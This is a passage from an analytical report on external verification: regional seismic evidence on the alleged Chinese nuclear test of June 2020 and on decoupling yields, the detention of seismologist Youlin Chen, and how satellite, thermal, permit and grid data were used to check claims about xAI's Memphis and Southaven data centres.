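| | Eight Dongbei stations | about 160–210 km for those with the clearest signals | Three events supplied by the operator, later made open |
| | P/S values from SMT | about 120 km | Published graph only |

All the clear recordings came from within about 200 kilometres. Outsiders had one good open recording from that range, from NE3C, and it was in the archive only because a temporary research project happened to be running. The Dongbei network was better placed, but Kim and colleagues relied on its operator to share the data. Both temporary networks closed in 2011, so outsiders studying later events of this size depend more on China's own stations. Kim and colleagues called for open access to such data because it can help explain ambiguous events.

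### The detention of Youlin Chen

Working with Chinese seismic data can also carry personal risks. In November 2024 Chinese state security agents detained Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born seismologist from Boston who has been a US citizen since 2011. The case became public on 14 July 2026, when AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) reported that he faced trial on spying charges, citing his wife, US lawmakers and two groups that help detainees.

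Chen had worked as a contractor for the US State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, often with Chinese colleagues. According to *Boston seismologist's family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention* (Samson, 2026), his work included a December 2020 study that used regional seismic data, some of it from China, to examine the six declared North Korean tests. The authorities charged him with espionage on 1 May 2025, and the possible sentences range from life imprisonment to death.

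His supporters say he was doing ordinary open research. The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026) reports that the work used publicly available data and that US authorities had approved it for release. His wife and US officials say investigators have repeatedly questioned him about it. The claim that the data were public is plausible, since Mudanjiang recorded all six tests and anyone can download its recordings. But other stations in the region are closed, and outsiders cannot check the claim without knowing which data the charge concerns.

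China rejects the claim that Chen is wrongfully detained and says it is handling the case according to law. Its foreign ministry did not deny that he was in prison (CBS News, *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained*, 2026). The US government has formally designated him as wrongfully detained, which gives his case high diplomatic priority. Senator Edward Markey has also taken up the case (Valerio and McCarthy, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, 2026).

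President Trump raised Chen's case with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Chen's family went public two months later because they saw no sign that China intended to release him, according to ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026). His wife said then that she had not been able to speak to him for more than 600 days. On 24 July 2026, Samson reported that Chen was still in detention and had not had a public trial.

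## The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is one faint signal, which a treaty station in Kazakhstan recorded from the direction of Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. Seismologists outside government also found the signal, but could not tell whether an explosion or a small earthquake had caused it. China denies carrying out a test.

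### The accusation and the first replies

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired the day before. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno brought up the Chinese test to explain what Trump meant. In the speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), DiNanno claimed that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and used decoupling to hide its activities. He gave the date of one test but not its time, magnitude or yield.

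His wording left it unclear whether the yield of hundreds of tons applied to the 2020 test or only to the tests in preparation. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, applied the figure to the 2020 test as well.

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had written only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. A former senior US official told CNN that the information about the 2020 test had been declassified, so the government had presumably known of it for some time.

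Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on the day of the speech. He said that the treaty's monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation "outright lies" in a statement to the news agency AFP. On 11 February the ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, called it "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China did not offer an alternative explanation for any seismic event, but the United States had not yet identified a specific event.

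### A time, a station and a magnitude

Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, identified the event on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The transcript is on the event's page, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). Yeaw had noticed people searching for the test on X and said he would make it easier for them. He gave the time as 09:18 UTC, the magnitude as 2.75 and the station as PS23, at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan. PS23 is one of the treaty network's primary seismic stations and lies about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

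Yeaw said there was very little possibility that the event was anything but a single explosion. In his view, the signal did not fit a mine blast and was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". He also said it fitted a nuclear test that had reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, though a seismogram cannot show whether such a reaction occurred. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that Yeaw would not give a yield or say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

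The CTBTO responded within hours. In the second CTBTO (2026) statement, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, and gave coordinates for both. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and he added that "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause".

The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) found it unclear why Floyd had reported no suspicious event at first and two unexplained ones 11 days later. Floyd's first statement may have concerned only events large enough to identify. But if analysts cannot determine what caused an event, they cannot rule out an explosion, so the first statement was firmer than the data allowed. Yeaw complained of an earlier shift, saying that the CTBTO had declared after Trump's announcement that its network could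 detect any test anywhere, and had acknowledged possible limits only after DiNanno's speech.

The two events do not appear in the treaty's bulletin. Kitov searched the bulletin for a large area around Lop Nor and found only one entry for 22 June, an earthquake 80 minutes later, and none for the days either side. The omission does not suggest concealment, because only Makanchi recorded a useful signal and an event normally needs several stations to qualify for the bulletin.

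### How loosely the events are located

The CTBTO's two positions are 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. They differ by 0.43 degrees of latitude and 0.41 degrees of longitude. One degree of latitude is about 111.2 kilometres, and at this latitude one degree of longitude is about 84 kilometres, so the distance between the positions is

d = √[(0.43 × 111.2)² + (0.41 × 84)²] = √(47.8² + 34.4²) ≈ 59 km

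Two unrelated events 12 seconds and 59 kilometres apart would be a strange coincidence. More probably, the events happened close together, and the 59-kilometre gap reflects the error in locating them.

The geometry supports this. Both positions are 860 to 880 kilometres from Makanchi, so nearly all the gap between them comes from a difference of about 4 degrees in the direction of arrival. At that distance, each degree of error moves the estimated location sideways by about 15 kilometres. An array can easily misjudge the direction of a weak signal by a few degrees.

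The distance from Makanchi is also doubtful. The CTBTO's positions are 140 to 160 kilometres farther from the station than the test site, which the press reported as 720 kilometres away, and Osugi also places the events well over 100 kilometres from the site. Each second of lag between the P and S waves corresponds to about 12 kilometres of distance, so an error of 12 or 13 seconds in the lag would account for the difference. With two arrivals about that far apart, an analyst could pair the S waves with the wrong P wave. This is only one possible explanation, and the events may have occurred away from the test site.

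Russia was cleared over the 1997 Kara Sea event because data from several stations placed it more than 100 kilometres from the Russian test site. A single array cannot locate the 2020 event precisely enough to clear China in the same way, or to place the event inside the Chinese test site. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an assessment by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, nevertheless states that the epicentre was beneath the site.

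The imprecise location would also have hampered an on-site inspection, had the treaty been in force. The smallest circle containing both positions covers about 2,700 square kilometres, but the treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000.

### The search before the time was known

Outsiders began checking the accusation before Yeaw's talk, when they knew only the date. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, reviewed public seismic data for 22 June and found no sign of an explosion near the test site. He thought decoupling might explain the lack of a signal, but still considered a full-scale test extremely unlikely.

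Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, searched earthquake catalogues and report no seismic event at Lop Nur in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from March and June 2020 showed no significant change, which neither supports nor disproves the accusation.

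The only catalogued event found in the region was an earthquake at 10:38 UTC, about 200 kilometres from the site, to which the USGS gave a magnitude of 4.1. It was unrelated to the signal at 09:18, but it helps show how accurately public catalogues locate events there. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre used 17 stations to locate it (EMSC, 2020), and the treaty's data centre used 19 P-wave readings, but their epicentres are about 44 kilometres apart, mostly from east to west. An event with P waves more than ten times weaker, recorded clearly at one station, could hardly be located more accurately.

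Kitov reanalysed the treaty network's waveform data. He did not know which time zone the officials had used for the date, so he processed three days, 21 to 23 June, for an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres. He used 76 past events as templates and searched the recordings for matching signals by cross-correlation. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, compared with the single one in the bulletin.

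No analyst had reviewed these 30 candidates, and Kitov did not single out any of them as a possible test. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which is daytime and evening in the region, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov inferred that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The result shows that small unlisted events are common in the region, but it does not show what happened at 09:18.

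The signal's significance therefore depends on how the US government found it. Twenty candidates in three nine-hour periods is an average of one every 81 minutes, so the chance that one would fall in a particular minute is only about 1 per cent. If other intelligence had pointed to a test at 09:18 and analysts then found a seismic signal at that time, coincidence would be unlikely. If they found the signal first, while searching years of recordings for anything that resembled an explosion, the match in time is not evidence of a test. Because Yeaw refused to discuss other intelligence, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

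### Checking the signal itself

Once Yeaw had given the time and the station, others could look for the signal. Within two days NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, announced that it had independently found a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nor. Liang quotes the institute's statement that P waves were strong compared with S waves, "a feature that can be consistent with explosive sources". But NORSAR also said that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when there is only one good station, and that it could not locate the epicentre precisely. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

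Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's work on seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence". This contradicts Yeaw's claim that the signal was entirely inconsistent with an earthquake, and Dando's position is better supported. Even past explosions at Lop Nor did not have higher P/S ratios than every nearby earthquake, and correcting the ratio for the waves' path is difficult when the location is uncertain by tens of kilometres. Outsiders also had little more than the P/S ratio to work with in 2020, whereas seismologists had several other methods for studying the ambiguous event of March 2003 near Lop Nor.

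In the last week of February, Yeaw presented the seismic trace to the Conference on Disarmament. The US comparison showed it alongside earthquake recordings, with the signals aligned at the first P wave. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist, began analysing the comparison publicly on Bluesky. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog article *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* includes one of his posts. Gibbons pointed out that another signal arrives about 10 seconds before the one the officials had aligned with the earthquakes' P waves. He had compared the arrivals across the array's sensors and found that both signals came from a similar direction. He had not published a conclusion when the blog article appeared.

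Gibbons's observation matters because an analyst who starts timing from the wrong arrival will get the wrong distance, and may also measure the P/S ratio in the wrong part of the recording. It also complicates Yeaw's description of a single explosion. The two signals may have come from separate sources, or from one source whose waves reached the station by different routes.

SWP has proposed that an explosion came first and that its underground cavity then collapsed. In August 2026, it wrote that the double signal fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mine blast, and that a collapse "is precisely what happened". SWP is much more certain than the evidence allows. Small earthquakes can also come in pairs, and the CTBTO and NORSAR, which examined the data, drew no such conclusion. Another difficulty is that, if SWP is right, the United States labelled the later signal, the collapse,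 as the explosion when it compared the traces.

The collapses at North Korea's 2017 test and the American Atrisco test came minutes after the explosions. Those explosions were far larger and melted their own cavities, so they do not rule out a collapse after 12 seconds in a man-made chamber. Analysts could test the idea by comparing the two signals' high-frequency energy, as they did for the North Korean collapse, but the comparison might be inconclusive with signals this weak.

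### Whether the Makanchi recordings were public

It is unclear when the public could first download the recordings from Makanchi, which Kazakhstan, as the station's owner, is free to publish.

Some of the station's measurements were public at the time. EMSC listed a P-wave arrival at a station called MK31 for an earthquake in western Tibet on 21 June 2020, the day before the alleged test. MK31's distance and direction from the earthquake match Makanchi's position. But an outsider cannot calculate a P/S ratio or the direction of a wave from an arrival time alone, and the listing for that earthquake does not help with the event at 09:18.

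By late February 2026, people outside the US government clearly had the waveform data. Gibbons needed recordings from several of the array's sensors to compare the signals across it, and Brumfiel calls the readings public. Neither fact shows that the public could have downloaded the data in 2020, since specialists may also obtain treaty data through a government or under contract.

Even with open data, outsiders would probably not have noticed the event in 2020. It was in no public catalogue, and nobody had a reason to look for one small signal among thousands. Similarly, nobody noticed the North Korean event of May 2010 in the open archive until Zhang and Wen published its time. Outsiders could search for a Chinese test once DiNanno gave the date, but to examine the evidence they also needed the time and station that Yeaw gave.

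### From a few tons to a kiloton

A magnitude of 2.75 implies a very small explosion if the device was in firm contact with the rock. With the constants for Lop Nor, the magnitude-yield formula gives 5 tons for the usual slope of 0.75 and 20 tons for the slope for small explosions. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, while Dando told Brumfiel that the yield was perhaps tens of tons. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department. *Lawyers, Guns & Money* gives the government's figure as 100 tons, but an explosion of that size in hard rock should have had a magnitude of about 3.5 to 3.7, so 10 tons is much more plausible.

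The recordings therefore rule out a test of hundreds of tons at that time, unless it was decoupled from the surrounding rock. A 200-ton explosion in firm contact with the rock would have produced P waves 10 to 15 times stronger than those recorded at Makanchi.

The true yield would then be the apparent yield multiplied by the decoupling factor. Liang cites the National Research Council for a factor of 70 in salt, the highest on record, and 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov adds that chemical explosions in long chambers resembling tunnels achieved a factor of only about 5 to 10. The table applies these factors to the range of estimates:

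| Apparent yield | Tunnel-shaped chamber (5–10) | Rock cavity (20–40) | Salt cavity (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons (NORSAR, low) | 15–30 tons | 60–120 tons | 210 tons |
| 10 tons (State Department) | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons (NORSAR, high) | 75–150 tons | 300–600 tons | 1,050 tons |
| 30 tons ("tens of tons") | 150–300 tons | 600–1,200 tons | 2,100 tons |

The same recording is consistent with yields from 15 tons to more than 2 kilotons. Dando's estimate for a decoupled explosion, from hundreds of tons to perhaps a kiloton, covers the middle values in the table.

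The salt column is the least likely. Liang points out that China conducted its earlier tests at Lop Nor in granite or other types of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a dry salt lake at the surface does not imply a thick salt deposit at depth, where a tester could make a cavity like the one used for the American Sterling test. Unless China found such a deposit, the factor of 20 to 40 is more appropriate, and it would be lower if the cavity was too small or the wrong shape.

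A suitable cavity would be a substantial piece of engineering. By Kitov's estimate, hiding a 1-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. At a given depth the volume required is proportional to the yield *Y*, so with *Y* in kilotons the radius in metres is roughly

r = 20 × Y^(1/3)

This gives 12 metres for 200 tons and 15 metres for 400 tons. Workers would have to dig out about 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock, which is feasible for a country that has been extending its test site. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that China had dug at least one new tunnel there in recent years.

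Floyd's 500-tonne threshold applies to an explosion in firm contact with rock. If decoupling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, an explosion would need a yield of 10 to 20 kilotons to produce the same signal. By the same formula, its cavity would have to be more than 40 metres in radius, so engineering limits would probably keep a decoupled test well below that yield. Even so, Floyd's threshold does not exclude a decoupled test of several hundred tons, which is what the United States alleges.

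The yield matters for judging what China could have learned from a test. According to the National Research Council's 2012 study, as Liang summarises it, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve implosion designs. SWP considers 200 to 400 tons too large for a typical safety test and thinks a test of a new warhead design more plausible. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that a failed safety test could accidentally reach a few hundred tons. However, such an accident would be hard to hide by decoupling unless the testers had already dug a large enough cavity.

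SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are much smaller. This reasoning is circular. The estimated yield is that high only if China decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to assume it did is the US claim that this was a hidden nuclear test. Without decoupling, the estimate is about 10 tons, which a chemical charge could easily produce.

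Radioactive gas would be better evidence. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any from the alleged test. Kitov argues that gases from an explosion in hard rock may seep out through cracks, and that only a salt deposit under thick impermeable layers can contain them fully. If the alleged test took place in granite, the absence of any reported gas is only weak evidence against it, because nobody detected gas from North Korea's 2009 test either.

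Agreement on the yield would not settle every dispute about compliance. Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang writes that all the negotiating states understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. A test of hundreds of tons would violate the treaty under any interpretation, but seismologists cannot detect the tiny releases of energy whose legality is disputed.

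### The tunnel experiment of September 2026

The US government has since tried to learn more about the signals from decoupled explosions. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at its Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as especially focused on detecting decoupled explosions, "the type of test" it said China had conducted in June 2020.

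The team added radioactive tracers to follow how gas moves from the explosion. It recorded the blast with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, gas samplers and weather instruments. It plans to use the data to check models and improve detection software. NNSA carried out several earlier experiments on hidden explosions between 2021 and 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that those results might explain why DiNanno's language in 2026 was much more definite than the language in earlier compliance reports.

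An experiment in Nevada could narrow the range of decoupling factors and indicate whether P/S ratios remain reliable for an explosion in a chamber, though it cannot show what happened at Lop Nor six years earlier. Outsiders would need the recordings to use the results. NNSA did not announce the size of the charge, the dimensions of the chamber, or whether it would release the data.

US officials have also made broader claims. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a *Washington Post* report of 9 March that American intelligence agencies believe China conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. Seismologists could compare recordings of several events and look for a common location, but officials have given a time only for the event at 09:18.

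### The earthquake of February 2022

Outsiders have better recordings of a larger event, of mb 4.8, that occurred close to the Lop Nor test site on 27 February 2022 at 19:52 UTC. If it had been an explosion in firm contact with the rock, the usual formula would give a yield of about 3 kilotons.

Its P waves were more than 100 times stronger than those of the 2020 event, and many stations recorded them. EMSC (2022) lists readings from seismological agencies in Germany, Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Russia, the United States and Kazakhstan, among others, so the location did not depend on any one government's stations.

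*The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) compared recordings of the event at stations in central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests in the area, and found that it resembled the earthquakes more closely. The study also located the event jointly with past nuclear tests whose positions were well known.

The signals were clearest in central Asia and Alaska, and weaker than expected in China, Europe and Australia. The researchers attributed this unevenness to how the source radiated its waves, since earthquakes radiate more strongly in some directions than in others. Detecting such a pattern requires stations in many directions from the source, but only one station was available for the 2020 event.

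No comparable dispute arose over the 2022 event, even though it was far larger and closer to the test site than the positions the CTBTO gave for 2020. Using open stations, seismologists could identify the 2022 event near Lop Nor, at magnitude 4.8, as an earthquake, but they struggled even to locate the magnitude 2.75 event of 2020.

### China's own recordings

Recordings from China's national seismic network are the most likely to settle the dispute, but much of its data is closed to foreigners. Stations nearer to Lop Nor would have recorded the event far more clearly than Makanchi did. In northeast China, stations within about 200 kilometres recorded the disputed North Korean event of May 2010, which had a magnitude of only 1.44. The 2020 event's signals would have been about 20 times stronger at the same distance.

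With recordings from three or more nearby stations in different directions, seismologists could locate the event to within a few kilometres. A location underneath one of the test site's tunnels would make the accusation much stronger, while one 100 kilometres from the site would leave it as weak as the 1997 accusation against Russia. The recordings could also show the direction of the first motion and whether there were two sources or one.

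The open station at Urumqi is also within regional range of Lop Nor. NORSAR refers to only one high-quality station, which suggests that Urumqi did not provide a comparable signal, perhaps because of noise or a gap in the data. One open station at regional distance is not enough for independent verification.

Paul Richards of Columbia University has long argued for access to such recordings. He and his colleagues called for open data over the North Korean event of 2010, and that call applies equally to Lop Nor. Richards later discussed the 2020 allegation in a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which also covered the main obstacles to better monitoring and what happens when policymakers reject a conclusion that technical experts strongly hold.

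China could publish its recordings without revealing anything about its weapons, and outsiders could check them for tampering by comparing them with each other and with the signal at Makanchi. SWP considers Beijing's failure to offer a convincing explanation a reason to take the accusation seriously. But China keeps much of its seismic data closed whether or not anyone has accused it of a test, so its silence is weak evidence of guilt. It has been secretive in other ways too, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined when the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site.

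Individual seismologists in China can do little to fill the gap, and the detention of Youlin Chen has probably made foreign colleagues more cautious about asking them. The United States could also release more data. SWP writes that national monitoring stations, which it does not name, recorded the event in addition to Makanchi. If American agencies have such recordings, publishing even one from a station in a different direction would give outsiders a second bearing on the source.

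## AI data centres observed from outside: images, heat, power and permits

Outsiders can also check some of the claims that companies and governments make about AI computing, such as how large a data centre is or where its electricity comes from. The mayor of Memphis, Tennessee, had said that 15 gas turbines were running at the data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2025, an environmental group used thermal images taken from an aircraft to show that 33 were giving off heat.

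### Counting turbines in Memphis

The data centre, Colossus, powers xAI's chatbot Grok. The local utility could not deliver enough electricity in time, so xAI parked gas turbines, each about the size of a semitrailer, beside the building. Residents noticed them in the summer of 2024. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for any permits for the site, and the department found none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

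SELC then arranged a flight over the site and reported on 9 April that there were 35 turbines. Mayor Paul Young, who had been in contact with the company, said, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," and added that the others were in storage (Taipei Times, 2025). An ordinary photograph cannot show whether a turbine is running, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. In those images, which SELC dates to 24 April, 33 turbines gave off significant heat.

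xAI, the mayor and the health department did not respond to requests for comment. At a public hearing on 25 April, the xAI executive Brent Mayo read a statement about the company's plans to meet high emissions standards and left before residents could speak, according to ProPublica, which also got no answer from xAI about the number of turbines. The statement estimated that tax revenue from the site would probably exceed $100 million by the following year, Fortune (2025) reported.

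The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure, though they record only one moment. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so a few of the 33 might have recently shut down. xAI could also have started more turbines between Young's remark and the flight, but neither the company nor the mayor offered that explanation. The images also do not show how much power each turbine was producing.

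On 1 May a new substation began supplying the site with 150 megawatts from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) said that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready in the autumn. Young later told the broadcaster WREG that the number of turbines had fallen from 35 to 21 and that the company would use only 15, for backup. On 2 July the county approved a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite image of 19 October shows 12 turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

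The turbine count did not settle whether xAI had broken the law, because the argument was about whether it needed a permit. The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of a 2024 permit for 15, but SELC's account suggests that no such permit existed until July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker who said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit.

The same dispute arose in Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line, where xAI installed turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2. In late January 2026 a journalist flew a thermal drone over 27 turbines that had no permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of them were running, and that public records showed xAI had used 18 since at least November. The state regulator did not contest the count but said the turbines were exempt because they were portable. xAI argued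 that it had relied on the regulator's advice, but on 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected the regulator's interpretation and allowed a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP to proceed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

### What makes a data stream useful

Seismic data were useful in the disputes over nuclear tests because testers could not easily suppress the signal, many of the stations were beyond their control, and analysts could calibrate against past explosions. The recordings also stayed in a permanent archive that anyone could use for free.

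The heat from the Memphis turbines was also hard to hide, because a gas turbine of this kind releases more energy as heat than it delivers as electricity, and xAI did not control the camera. But SELC recorded the heat only when it chose to fly, so nobody can now count the turbines that were hot on other days. Counting turbines required no calibration, but estimating their output in megawatts would have.

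Several other kinds of data can help show where AI computing happens and how much of it a site can do. The prices for optical images come from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Data | Publisher | Detail | Delay | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical images | European Space Agency (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | Days | Worldwide | None |
| Commercial optical images | Airbus, Planet Labs, Vantor | 50 cm or better | Days for a new order | Worldwide | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² |
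| Satellite thermal images | SatVu | 3.5 m | Days to weeks | Sites that customers order | Paid |
| Thermal images from aircraft and drones | Campaigners, journalists | Single machines | Days | Where the state allows flights | A flight |
| Air-quality permits | State and local regulators | Number and size of generators | Often before construction | Mainly the US | None |
| Grid-connection requests | Some utilities and grid operators | Megawatts per site | Often before supply begins | Patchy | None where public |
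| Electricity demand | US government, European grid operators | Hourly total for a region | Hours to days | US, Europe | None |

### Optical images

Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts need images with a resolution of about 50 centimetres to recognise these features, and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit.

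The free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for that, but they show land clearing and new buildings, and anyone can use the archive to check a company's announcement after the fact. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April, and that what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open no later than autumn 2025 was clearly unrealistic. By April the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

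Checking a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for large patches of cleared land, but only after the *New York Times* had reported that Amazon was building there. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even the largest data centres without some idea of where to look.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic in *How to Catch a GPU*. They estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect uses about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container.

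The only evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four below it. Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one by searching a whole country. The limit is therefore much less well established than a seismic detection threshold.

Even correctly identifying a site as a data centre may not reveal what kind of computing it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, a more pessimistic view than Epoch AI's. Older and smaller AI sites are probably harder to distinguish because they look more like ordinary data centres.

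### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly and need constant cooling.

The British company SatVu sells the sharpest commercial thermal images from orbit. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. SatVu released the image on 7 May.

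At that resolution, a turbine the size of a semitrailer would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A satellite could show that a row of turbines was hot, but telling 33 running turbines from 15 would be difficult unless they stood well apart. Outsiders would still need an aircraft or drone for an exact count.

The archive also has a long gap. SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, so the company had nothing in orbit when the mayor of Memphis made his claim. Researchers can apply for the 2023 images through ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. This arrangement is more like the test-ban organisation's research contracts than the open seismic archive. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites go back decades, but each measurement covers an area about 100 metres across, large enough to blend a row of turbines with a neighbouring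 roof.

### Air-quality permits

Backup generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so American data centres usually need a permit for them. The permit applications often list the number and capacity of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner, and some contain blueprints. Local governments typically put the applications online. ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists a federal register of facilities and their compliance history, along with registers from California's air districts.

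A permit application can also give a rough figure for power. The application for 41 turbines at Southaven contained an estimate that they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Gas turbines of this type emit roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so those emissions correspond to an average output of about 1.2 gigawatts. This is an upper limit, because applicants normally assume that the equipment runs all the time.

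Permits can mislead because the observed company writes the application, and it may later change its plans or install equipment without applying. For most of the first year in Memphis, the turbines had no permit, so a researcher who relied on the registers would have concluded that there were no turbines. Regulators outside the United States also publish much less.

Backup generators used to be a good guide to a site's total power, because companies sized them to carry the full load. Epoch AI finds that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centres, some of which have backup capacity far below their peak demand.

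### Grid connections and electricity demand

A company that wants grid power has to tell the utility how much. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image showing an existing 8-megawatt substation next to Colossus and a planned one of 150 megawatts. A later image showed a third substation about as big as the planned one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from its size that it had a capacity of another 150 megawatts, and the utility announced the same figure in May 2025.

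Such requests can reveal a company's plans early. The utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests when the company announced a rapid expansion, according to *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus' supercomputer* (Mathews, 2025). But a request does not show how much electricity a site will use or when. The Memphis figures also left out the turbines, which supplied most of the power before May 2025.

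Data on electricity demand come closer to showing actual use. The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for each grid region free of charge, and the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, does the same for its members. These figures combine all customers in a region. In a region that uses 30,000 megawatts, a 300-megawatt data centre adds 1 per cent, less than the effect of a change in the weather.

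Records for individual customers would be far more informative, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. Outsiders cannot get these records without the utilities' cooperation. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similarly flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts.

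On-site turbines do not show up in grid demand data. Their exhaust may appear in air-quality measurements, but only faintly. SELC mentions a study that used NASA data and found a 3 per cent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, which is far too small to indicate how many turbines are there.

### Combining the evidence

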